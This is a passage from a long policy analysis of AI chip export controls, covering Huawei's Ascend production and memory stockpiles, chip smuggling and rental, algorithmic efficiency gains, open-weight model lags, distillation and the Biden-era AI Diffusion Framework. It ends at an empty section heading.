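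Renting chips reduces visibility much less than smuggling them. The chips stay in a known building outside China, the operator has records of who used them, and a government can order the operator to stop renting them out. The November rule is meant to deny China compute, but it also reduces this visibility somewhat. If data centers in Southeast Asia now sell the chips their Chinese tenants were using, and smugglers buy them, officials will lose track of chips they could have inspected.

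## Stockpiled chips and China's own production

Chinese companies can also buy accelerators designed in China, of which Huawei's Ascend series is the most important. But many of the Ascend chips sold so far contain foreign parts that Huawei stockpiled before it lost access to them.

### What Huawei stored

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator in 2025, combines two large processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) with eight stacks of HBM. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, so Huawei ordered TSMC dies through an intermediary, Sophgo, in violation of US export controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies this way, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs.

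Most of the memory reached China legally. On December 2, 2024, after months of press reports that restrictions on HBM were coming, the United States announced them, and they took full effect on December 31. Samsung alone sent 11.4 million stacks to China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. China received about 13 million stacks from all suppliers, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Particle News reports that Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped selling to Huawei after 2020. But a teardown of the 910C showed their memory beside TSMC's dies, so intermediaries must have passed it on.

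Chinese chipmakers have used similar delays to stock up on equipment. When the United States tightens its controls, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies rush to order years' worth of machines in the meantime. Stockpiled machines are worth more than stockpiled dies because they can keep producing chips.

According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI, in its analysis of Huawei's plans, expects the stockpiled memory chips to run out in 2026.

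### Memory is the main limit

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 unless it could smuggle in more HBM. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI more recently estimated that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, the same number Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

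The forecast was too low mainly because Huawei designed a chip that doesn't need HBM. The Ascend 950PR probably uses a slower, cheaper kind of memory that CXMT already makes in volume. Slow memory has little effect on how fast a chip processes a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. It slows the writing of the answer more, because the chip has to keep rereading the language model from memory. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for processing prompts and saves its scarce HBM for a sister chip, the 950DT.

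The table shows Epoch AI's breakdown by memory source. The last column converts the units into H100 equivalents, counting a 950 as about half an H100 and a 910C as about four-fifths, the ratings that Epoch's totals imply.

| Ascend model | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
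| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Foreign memory therefore still accounts for more than 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue and calls them highly speculative.

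The figure for Chinese HBM is also uncertain. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. CXMT may be supplying more than it admits, or Huawei may be using more foreign memory than Epoch AI assumes, which would be harder for Huawei to replace.

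### SMIC's wafers and yield

Estimates of how many advanced wafers China can make differ by a factor of three or more. *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (TrendForce, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that output was fewer than 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026 and that the target was 100,000 within one to two years. Patel and colleagues had estimated SMIC's capacity at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called the first figure conservative. The bank UBS, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimates all Chinese capacity at 28 nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000, which would leave far less for 7 nm.

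Some of the disagreement comes from comparing capacity, meaning what the machines could process, with actual output. But that can't explain why UBS estimates a lower capacity than Patel and colleagues while counting more processes. SMIC's own figures don't help much, because the total that AnySilicon reports, about 1.1 million wafers a month in 8-inch equivalents, covers every process the company runs. Outsiders have to guess the 7 nm share.

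Yield matters as much as the number of wafers. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone processors working would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies working. By the same formula, about 18 percent of the 910C's 665-square-millimeter dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the 950's 400-square-millimeter dies. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would provide about 50 good dies for the 950 and about 14 for the 910C. This is probably why Huawei gave the 950, its newer chip, smaller dies.

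At 50 good dies per wafer, SMIC could make all the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate with fewer than 5,000 wafers a month, even if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging. The lowest estimate of China's wafer output is well above that, although phone processors and other companies' accelerators need wafers too. According to 3DTested, JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with only 800,000 to 850,000 dies in 2026, about a third less silicon than those 950s contain. But the bank counted in dies of 700 square millimeters, which waste much more of each wafer. For now, memory probably limits production more than the supply of dies does.

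### Why counting chips misleads

Published figures for Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 800,000 chips. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) published in December 2025, the US Commerce Department gave the lowest figure, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. The sources count different things. Some count dies, and a 910C contains two. Some leave out dies made by TSMC, and others count what SMIC could produce, even if there is no memory to go with it.

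Even an accurate count of finished chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's shipments nearly double from 2025 to 2026, but that the computing power they provide rises by only about 50%, because the new 950 is slower than the 910C.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. But Nvidia's would match the computing power of 23 million H100s and Huawei's that of 880,000, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total. McGuire estimated a year earlier that Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 even if it made 2 million chips, and only 2 percent as much in 2027 even if it made 4 million. McGuire wants to keep the export controls and so has a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, but these production assumptions were generous to Huawei.

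H100 equivalents are an imperfect measure because they leave out memory speed, networking and software. Huawei does better on memory speed and connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, but its software is much worse. When DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

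If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. By then, Huawei's weak processors will hold it back more than they do now. SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Huawei doesn't plan to compensate by stacking processor dies in its Ascends until 2030.

### How a shrinking share can still be dangerous

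Export controls act mainly on the flow of chips (the number that factories add, or wear removes, over a year) rather than the stock (the number that exist at one moment). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses supply data to estimate China's stock at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, though this figure is reliable only to within an order of magnitude. A companion ChinaTalk article reaches the same number by working backward from the computing that Chinese models need, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends on an assumed utilization rate. The article calculates a need for at least 558,000 H100 equivalents, and gets 2.8 million by assuming that the whole fleet is only 20 percent utilized. At 40 percent, the answer would be 1.4 million.

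Suppose that China has 2.8 million H100 equivalents, gets no more chips from anywhere, and loses a fifth of the original stock each year, for a maximum service life of five years. Suppose also that the world has 40 million, roughly the 15 million of January 2026 plus Nvidia's output for the year, and that this total doubles annually. After t years:

China's share = 2.8 × (1 − t ÷ 5) ÷ (40 × 2ᵗ)

| Years from now | Chinese stock | World stock | China's share | Training runs of 100,000 chips at once |
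|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 million | 40 million | 7% | 28 |
| 1 | 2.24 million | 80 million | 2.8% | 22 |
| 2 | 1.68 million | 160 million | 1.1% | 16 |
| 3 | 1.12 million | 320 million | 0.35% | 11 |
| 4 | 0.56 million | 640 million | 0.09% | 5 |

In four years China's share falls by a factor of 80, but its stock of chips falls only by a factor of 5. The share is what matters in a race for the best model. If a dangerous model needs a fixed amount of compute, though, the size of the stock matters, and the old chips could still train several such models at once. Better algorithms would increase that number.

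Five years may also be too short a lifespan for the chips. Commercial data centers often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but a country that can't buy newer ones would keep the old ones running. If the chips lasted ten years, China would still have 1.68 million after four years.

Even under a complete cutoff, China's own production would keep its stock of chips roughly level. The Ascends with Chinese memory in Epoch AI's estimate add up to about 500,000 H100 equivalents a year, nearly enough to replace the 560,000 that wear out annually in the example. The stock would grow as memory production increased. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but about as much as the world had in January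 2026.

### The chips already in data centers

An agreement to limit AI development would have to cover the AI chips that already exist in the rest of the world as well as those in China. Barnett points out that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, which makes the chips easier to find, but nobody has published a complete list of these sites. According to McGuire, the largest data center in late 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 15 million H100 equivalents that existed in January 2026 would have filled at least 55 sites of that size. Since most sites are smaller, inspectors would probably have had to visit hundreds.

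As with smuggled chips, a small missing share could be enough for a secret training run. To leave fewer than 100,000 chips unaccounted for, inspectors would have to find 99.3 percent of a stock of 15 million, 99.75 percent of 40 million, or 99.94 percent of 160 million. If the world's stock keeps growing, inspectors will need to find a larger share of it, even if the chips stay just as concentrated.

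Governments may make this harder on purpose. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban could stockpile chips in advance, much as China stockpiled memory before the HBM controls. They may also refuse to let rivals inspect military data centers. Under any plan to gather chips in monitored places, even a government that honestly declared everything would have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden sites.

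Recording new chips as they leave the factory would gradually reduce the number of unrecorded chips in use, because the existing ones wear out. If recording began now and every chip lasted at most five years, few unrecorded chips would be left in the early 2030s. But the records would have to cover SMIC as well as TSMC, and each year of delay would add another year's production to the chips inspectors would have to find.

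### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Critics say export controls push Chinese companies to replace American technology sooner. Chinese buyers have moved toward domestic chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 units of its main accelerator in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm TrendForce projected Chinese suppliers would have about half of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. By October, Huawei leader Eric Xu was saying that the company's Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though the company admitted that Nvidia's share is hard to measure.

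Huawei's response is the strongest evidence that export controls change what companies do. Three years after losing access to TSMC, it was selling phones with 7 nm processors made by SMIC. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022. China set up its lithography company in 2002, and Huawei released software for programming its Ascend chips in 2018, a year before the first American restrictions on the company. Even CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, which blames the controls for China's all-out effort, describes China as "doubling down on its existing deeply subsidized development efforts". Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) gives an example from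 another industry. In the early 2000s China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments so its own card network could develop, although no foreign government was restricting their services.

China's government also kept discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 and H200 after Washington allowed their sale, so buyers did not move to domestic chips entirely by choice. Nvidia has reported some H200 shipments, so Brookings overstates the decline when it says American companies now have "exactly zero" share of the market. Reuters reported in November, in a story that CFR lists, that Washington had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, though approval doesn't mean delivery. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) cites a Reuters report that they had expressed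 interest in more than six million Nvidia cards, four times Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

Brookings argues that Beijing distrusts American suppliers partly because of Washington's reversals on the H20. If so, the controls strengthened China's older policy of producing its own chips, and lifting them now would not undo that effect. The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to share Beijing's goal.

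Banning Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, but restricting memory and equipment limits what it can sell them. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory, compared with about 300,000 using only Chinese HBM. The 5 million figure is probably too high, because it relies on their high estimate of SMIC's capacity and assumes all of it goes to Ascend chips. Still, the HBM controls clearly slowed China's switch to domestic chips, even as the chip controls increased demand for them.

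The result so far is a shortage. The 910C was sold out by August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026) reports that Huawei can't meet domestic demand and is limiting exports. After Washington restricted rented chips in November, Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The shortage slows Chinese AI developers now, but it also guarantees Huawei and CXMT buyers for whatever they can produce, which makes it easier to pay for new factories.

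Substitution also makes China's AI chips harder for other governments to count. They can't count Ascend chips from TSMC's records, as they could Nvidia's accelerators, so they have to rely on teardowns, leaked plans and the revenue of memory distributors.

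## Algorithmic efficiency and the shrinking need for chips

Chinese developers can get more chips through smuggling, renting and domestic production, but they can also do more with the chips they have. As algorithmic efficiency improves, developers need less compute each year to reach the same AI capability. Efficiency improves when researchers find better model designs, training data or training methods. Once researchers publish an improvement, developers anywhere can use it, and chip controls don't stop them.

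### Chinese open-weight models

The clearest evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, the version weakened for export, for about 2.8 million chip-hours. A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations:

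training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's active parameters are those it uses to process any one token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. By the same formula, Kimi K2, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴. These figures leave out experiments and failed runs. The formula requires the number of active parameters and training tokens, so the total of 2.8 trillion parameters in Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is not enough to estimate how much compute Moonshot used.

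V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, a leading American model that OpenAI had released seven months earlier. SemiAnalysis gave V3 94.1 points and GPT-4o 95.5 on a composite of benchmarks. Chinese companies have dominated open-weight releases since then. Lambert (2026), *Open Language Models*, has a timeline of key releases up to October in which all four models from 2026 are Chinese.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, using an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight release, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3, no open-weight model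 had surpassed it, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry finds a wider gap for hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that the lag depends on whether the test questions are public.

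| Measurement | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

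The private benchmarks probably give a fairer picture, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not. All these measurements also leave out unreleased models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic had an internal model in November that scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. The real lag is therefore longer than the lag between released models.

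Limited access to chips can't be the only reason open-weight models lag. Amazon, which faces no export controls at home, published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, and Ergo was 175 days behind. That put the best American open-weight model about three months behind the best Chinese one. Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo than Moonshot put into Kimi, but if so, effort and skill can outweigh a large advantage in hardware.

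### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers usually express an algorithmic improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, its gain is 2. The result is often the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used the losses of 230 models to estimate a total gain of about 20,000 over nine years, an average of about threefold a year.

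Pretraining loss misses much of what users care about, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead. No single benchmark works for long, because old models score near zero on hard tests and new models score near 100 percent on easy ones. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula:

expected score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

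Here σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 percent, and the slope is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Researchers find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. With every model on one scale, they can compare how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. Their method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which they admit isn't true. Claude models, for instance, do better at coding than their overall capability predicts.

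AI companies can measure their own gains more directly because they know how their older methods perform at different amounts of compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses at how they do this, using invented numbers. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, the company would report a 3.3-fold gain.

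### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60

Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by 3 to 60 times a year. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss, so estimates based only on loss would miss the improvement. 机器之心 reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss of 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

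Training data makes a similar difference. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. With better models alone, the yearly factor would be about 1.2.

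The answer also depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tried to account for a 22,000-fold efficiency gain by retraining small models without individual innovations. The innovations tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and those that couldn't be tested were estimated to add less than another tenfold. Together, they explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

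Most of the remainder seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It improves faster with more compute than the LSTM networks it replaced. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage was about 77 times at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so applying the result to frontier models requires a big extrapolation. But if they're right, a government can't assume that a gain measured on the largest models also applies to models trained on a small cluster.

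Davidson's example shows how growing compute can inflate a company's efficiency figure. If the new methods work best at large scale, some of the 3.3-fold gain comes from the larger training run. At the old scale of 10²⁵ operations, the new methods might match what the old methods could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is only a 2.5-fold gain.

The right estimate of algorithmic efficiency gains depends on the question. Gains at the frontier, including those from reinforcement learning and data, matter for the race between leading developers, while a group with 1,000 chips benefits only from gains available at that scale. Sixfold a year is a reasonable middle estimate for frontier models, but it could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two.

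### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published evidence that efficiency has become more important than the size of training runs (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Kaplan disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

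An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 28,000 H100s about 103 days. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that the chips in China are equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, so the run would use 1 percent of them. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, China has enough chips for the run.

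Kaplan's disclosure suggests that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act may miss frontier models, because both use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to decide which models to regulate. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. 机器之心 also reports Kaplan's view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use so much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

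### How long a follower needs to catch up

A simple model shows what a hardware lead is worth. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute for training its best model as a follower has. The follower's compute grows by a factor of k each year, and better methods make every unit of compute a times as productive. After t years the follower can do (a × k)ᵗ times as much as it can today. It reaches the leader's present capability when this equals R, so the capability lag is:

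t = ln(R) ÷ ln(a × k)

With R = 10, a = 6 and k = 2, the lag is ln(10) ÷ ln(12) ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months. With R = 100, it is about 22 months, only twice as long for a lead ten times as large, because the follower's progress compounds each year. The table shows how the lag varies with the rate of efficiency gains if the follower's compute doubles yearly.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Lag if the leader has 10 times the compute | Lag if the leader has 100 times the compute |
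|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 11 months | 22 months |
| 60 | 6 months | 12 months |

With algorithmic efficiency improving sixfold a year, stopping the follower's supply of chips (k = 1) would lengthen the 11-month lag to about 15 months. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much enforcement would lengthen the lag. Rhodium Group's stricter scenario for 2027 doubles the American lead in compute from 6 times to 12 times. If the compute used for each side's best models followed the same ratio, the lag would rise from 8.7 months to 12. Doubling the ratio adds 3.3 months regardless of its starting value.

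The lag is the time the follower takes to reach the leader's present level, but the leader keeps advancing during that time. If the leader's compute also doubles each year, it will still have ten times as much as the follower when the follower reaches that level, and the lag will stay at 11 months. Better methods help the leader as well, so defenders of chip controls are right that efficiency gains alone don't let a follower overtake the leader.

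All this assumes that both sides have the same methods at the same time. If the leader kept secret a method that tripled its training efficiency, a tenfold lead in chips would act like a thirtyfold lead, and the lag would be 16 months instead of 11. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has no access to their training data. Chinese companies may also have methods that American ones lack, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have published many of theirs.

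The lag between public models is shorter than the gap in chips would suggest. At 12-fold annual growth, a lag of three months implies a ratio of only 1.9, while nine months implies 6.4. One explanation is that American companies have far more chips in total but divide them among many projects and customers, so the compute behind individual models may differ much less. Public benchmarks may also overstate the capabilities of Chinese models, and Chinese developers may learn directly from American ones.

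### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to write similar text. The strong model's developer has already paid for the compute that made those answers possible.

Distillation can take the follower very little compute. Suppose it collects a million answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens. Training a model the size of Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters, on all of them once would take about 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/3,000 of what K2's main training needed. A hundred H100s could do this in about seven hours. The follower still has to train the underlying model first, so distillation mainly replaces the compute-intensive later stages.

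When DeepSeek released R1, it compared two ways of improving an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition to 47 percent, while training it on R1's answers brought the score to 72.6 percent with far less compute. The test covered a fairly small model and problems with clear answers, but Chinese models have caught up fastest on such problems.

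American companies believe that Chinese developers distill their models too. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the companies' models, and part of Kimi's success surely comes from Moonshot's own research.

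Chip controls can't prevent distillation, since a follower needs little more than an internet connection and a way to pay. The leading companies can make it harder by hiding their models' reasoning and closing suspicious accounts. They can also keep their best models private, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in late 2026. Because a follower can't distill a model it can't use, distillation shortens its lag behind released models more than its lag behind the best private ones. Distillation is also a poor way to take the lead, because a model trained on another model's answers usually inherits that model's limits.

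### When the danger is a fixed capability

The leader's continuing progress doesn't help a government that wants to keep some dangerous ability rare. If a model with that ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and the requirement falls sixfold a year, after three years it takes:

10²⁶ ÷ 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²³ operations

That is only about 1.5 times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization performs 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and would finish in about two weeks.

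| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after three years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 15 weeks |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2 weeks |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 19 minutes |

In the last case, a single H100 could do the training in two weeks. Training the model has no known minimum compute requirement, unlike a bomb, which needs a minimum amount of fissile material. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a data center with just under 760 H100s, the threshold for the American rule on rented chips, could train the model in 18 days.

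Barnett notes that as governments lower a limit on training compute to keep up with algorithmic efficiency, they have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. If one consumer graphics card were eventually enough for the training they want to limit, controlling compute would become hopeless. SemiAnalysis thinks smugglers have moved about a million chips, which would be enough for a thousand clusters of the size in the table.

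Gundlach and colleagues provide the best reason to doubt the faster rows. Some methods that save a lot of compute in a huge training run save little in a small one, so a group with 1,000 chips may not get the full sixfold gain. If its gain were only threefold, the group would need more than three months, which is still feasible. Slower progress at small scale would give governments more time, perhaps several years, but the need for chips would still shrink.

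### The compute that research needs

Restricting chips might also slow algorithmic progress, because developers test new ideas by training models. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

Many important ideas needed very little computing power. The researchers who invented the transformer in 2017 used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and didn't require training a whole model. If a government had limited every researcher to the capacity of eight H100s, about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible. Barnett concludes that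 American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

The conclusion may be too pessimistic about controls. Published papers rarely include the compute researchers spent on failed ideas or on checking that a method also works in a large model. The experiments are also getting bigger. Excluding those with negligible compute, the number of operations per experiment grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the capacity of the hardware used by a factor of about 2.1. If that continues to 2028, the median innovation will need roughly 1,000 H100s. A sanctioned Chinese company could still find that many, but it could run fewer such experiments at once than an American competitor.

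If the leader in AI spends a billion dollars finding out which of 50 methods works, a follower can get the answer from a paper, a former employee or a spy, without repeating the failed experiments. Compute limits would slow the discovery of new methods mainly if they applied to the leader. Export controls don't limit the leader's research, which is one reason some proposals for restraining AI would restrict research itself.

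### Running models at scale

Using AI on a large scale takes many chips, even if training a model takes few. A few chips can run one copy of a frontier model, but a country has to run a great many copies at once if it wants AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) in its companies, laboratories and armed forces.

The number of chips needed to run AI agents depends on the model and on how well the software uses the hardware. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If a model has 100 billion active parameters and each agent produces 50 tokens a second, each agent needs 10¹³ operations a second. Chips generating text are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. If an H100 therefore reaches only 10 percent of its maximum speed, or 10¹⁴ operations a second, one chip could support ten agents, and a million agents would need 100,000 chips.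 Better algorithms would reduce that number for both sides, so the country with ten times the chips could still run ten times the agents.

Chip controls are therefore better at limiting how much a rival can use AI than at keeping it from having a capable model. A hardware lead could matter a great deal in an economic or military contest where millions of agents work at once, but it offers little protection against a small group using one copy of a model to help make a biological weapon.

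Large numbers of agents could also speed up AI research. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. The side with more chips could run more of these agents and might pull further ahead, provided it kept their discoveries secret. Leaked discoveries would reduce the number of chips everyone else needs.

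## Attaching conditions to chip access through the AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It is the closest any government has come to using the chip chokepoint to set rules for how others develop AI. Earlier controls mostly determined who could buy advanced chips. The framework required a license to export them to any country, but eased that requirement for buyers who accepted conditions on how they guarded, counted and used the chips.

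### Three tiers of countries

Under the framework, eighteen allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and most of western Europe, could buy as many chips as they wanted. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, could expect to be refused. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts about 120 countries in the middle tier, where the rule capped imports. These included Israel, Singapore and some members of the European Union, such as Poland and Portugal.

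The caps limited total processing performance, the same measure used in the November 2026 rule on rented chips. Each country's basic allowance of 790 million units was equivalent to 50,000 H100s. The table combines the text of the rule, from AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), with the chip numbers in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

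| Buyer | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small buyer outside the embargoed countries | 26.9 million units a year without a license | 1,700 |
| Middle-tier country | 790 million units for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Middle-tier country with a government agreement | Twice that | 100,000 |
| Approved company, in one middle-tier country | 5,064 million units by 2027 | 320,000 |
| Approved company from a top-tier country | 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, 25 percent in all of them | No fixed number |

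Chips that went to approved companies did not count against a country's allowance, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

The caps alone wouldn't have prevented frontier training. A middle-tier country could have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half months with little more than half of its basic allowance. The framework therefore also restricted training directly. Approved operators needed permission to train the most advanced closed models in a middle-tier country or for a customer based in one. Without it, they could still sell access to finished models and adapt an existing model, using up to a quarter as many operations as its original training.

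### Guards, audits and model weights

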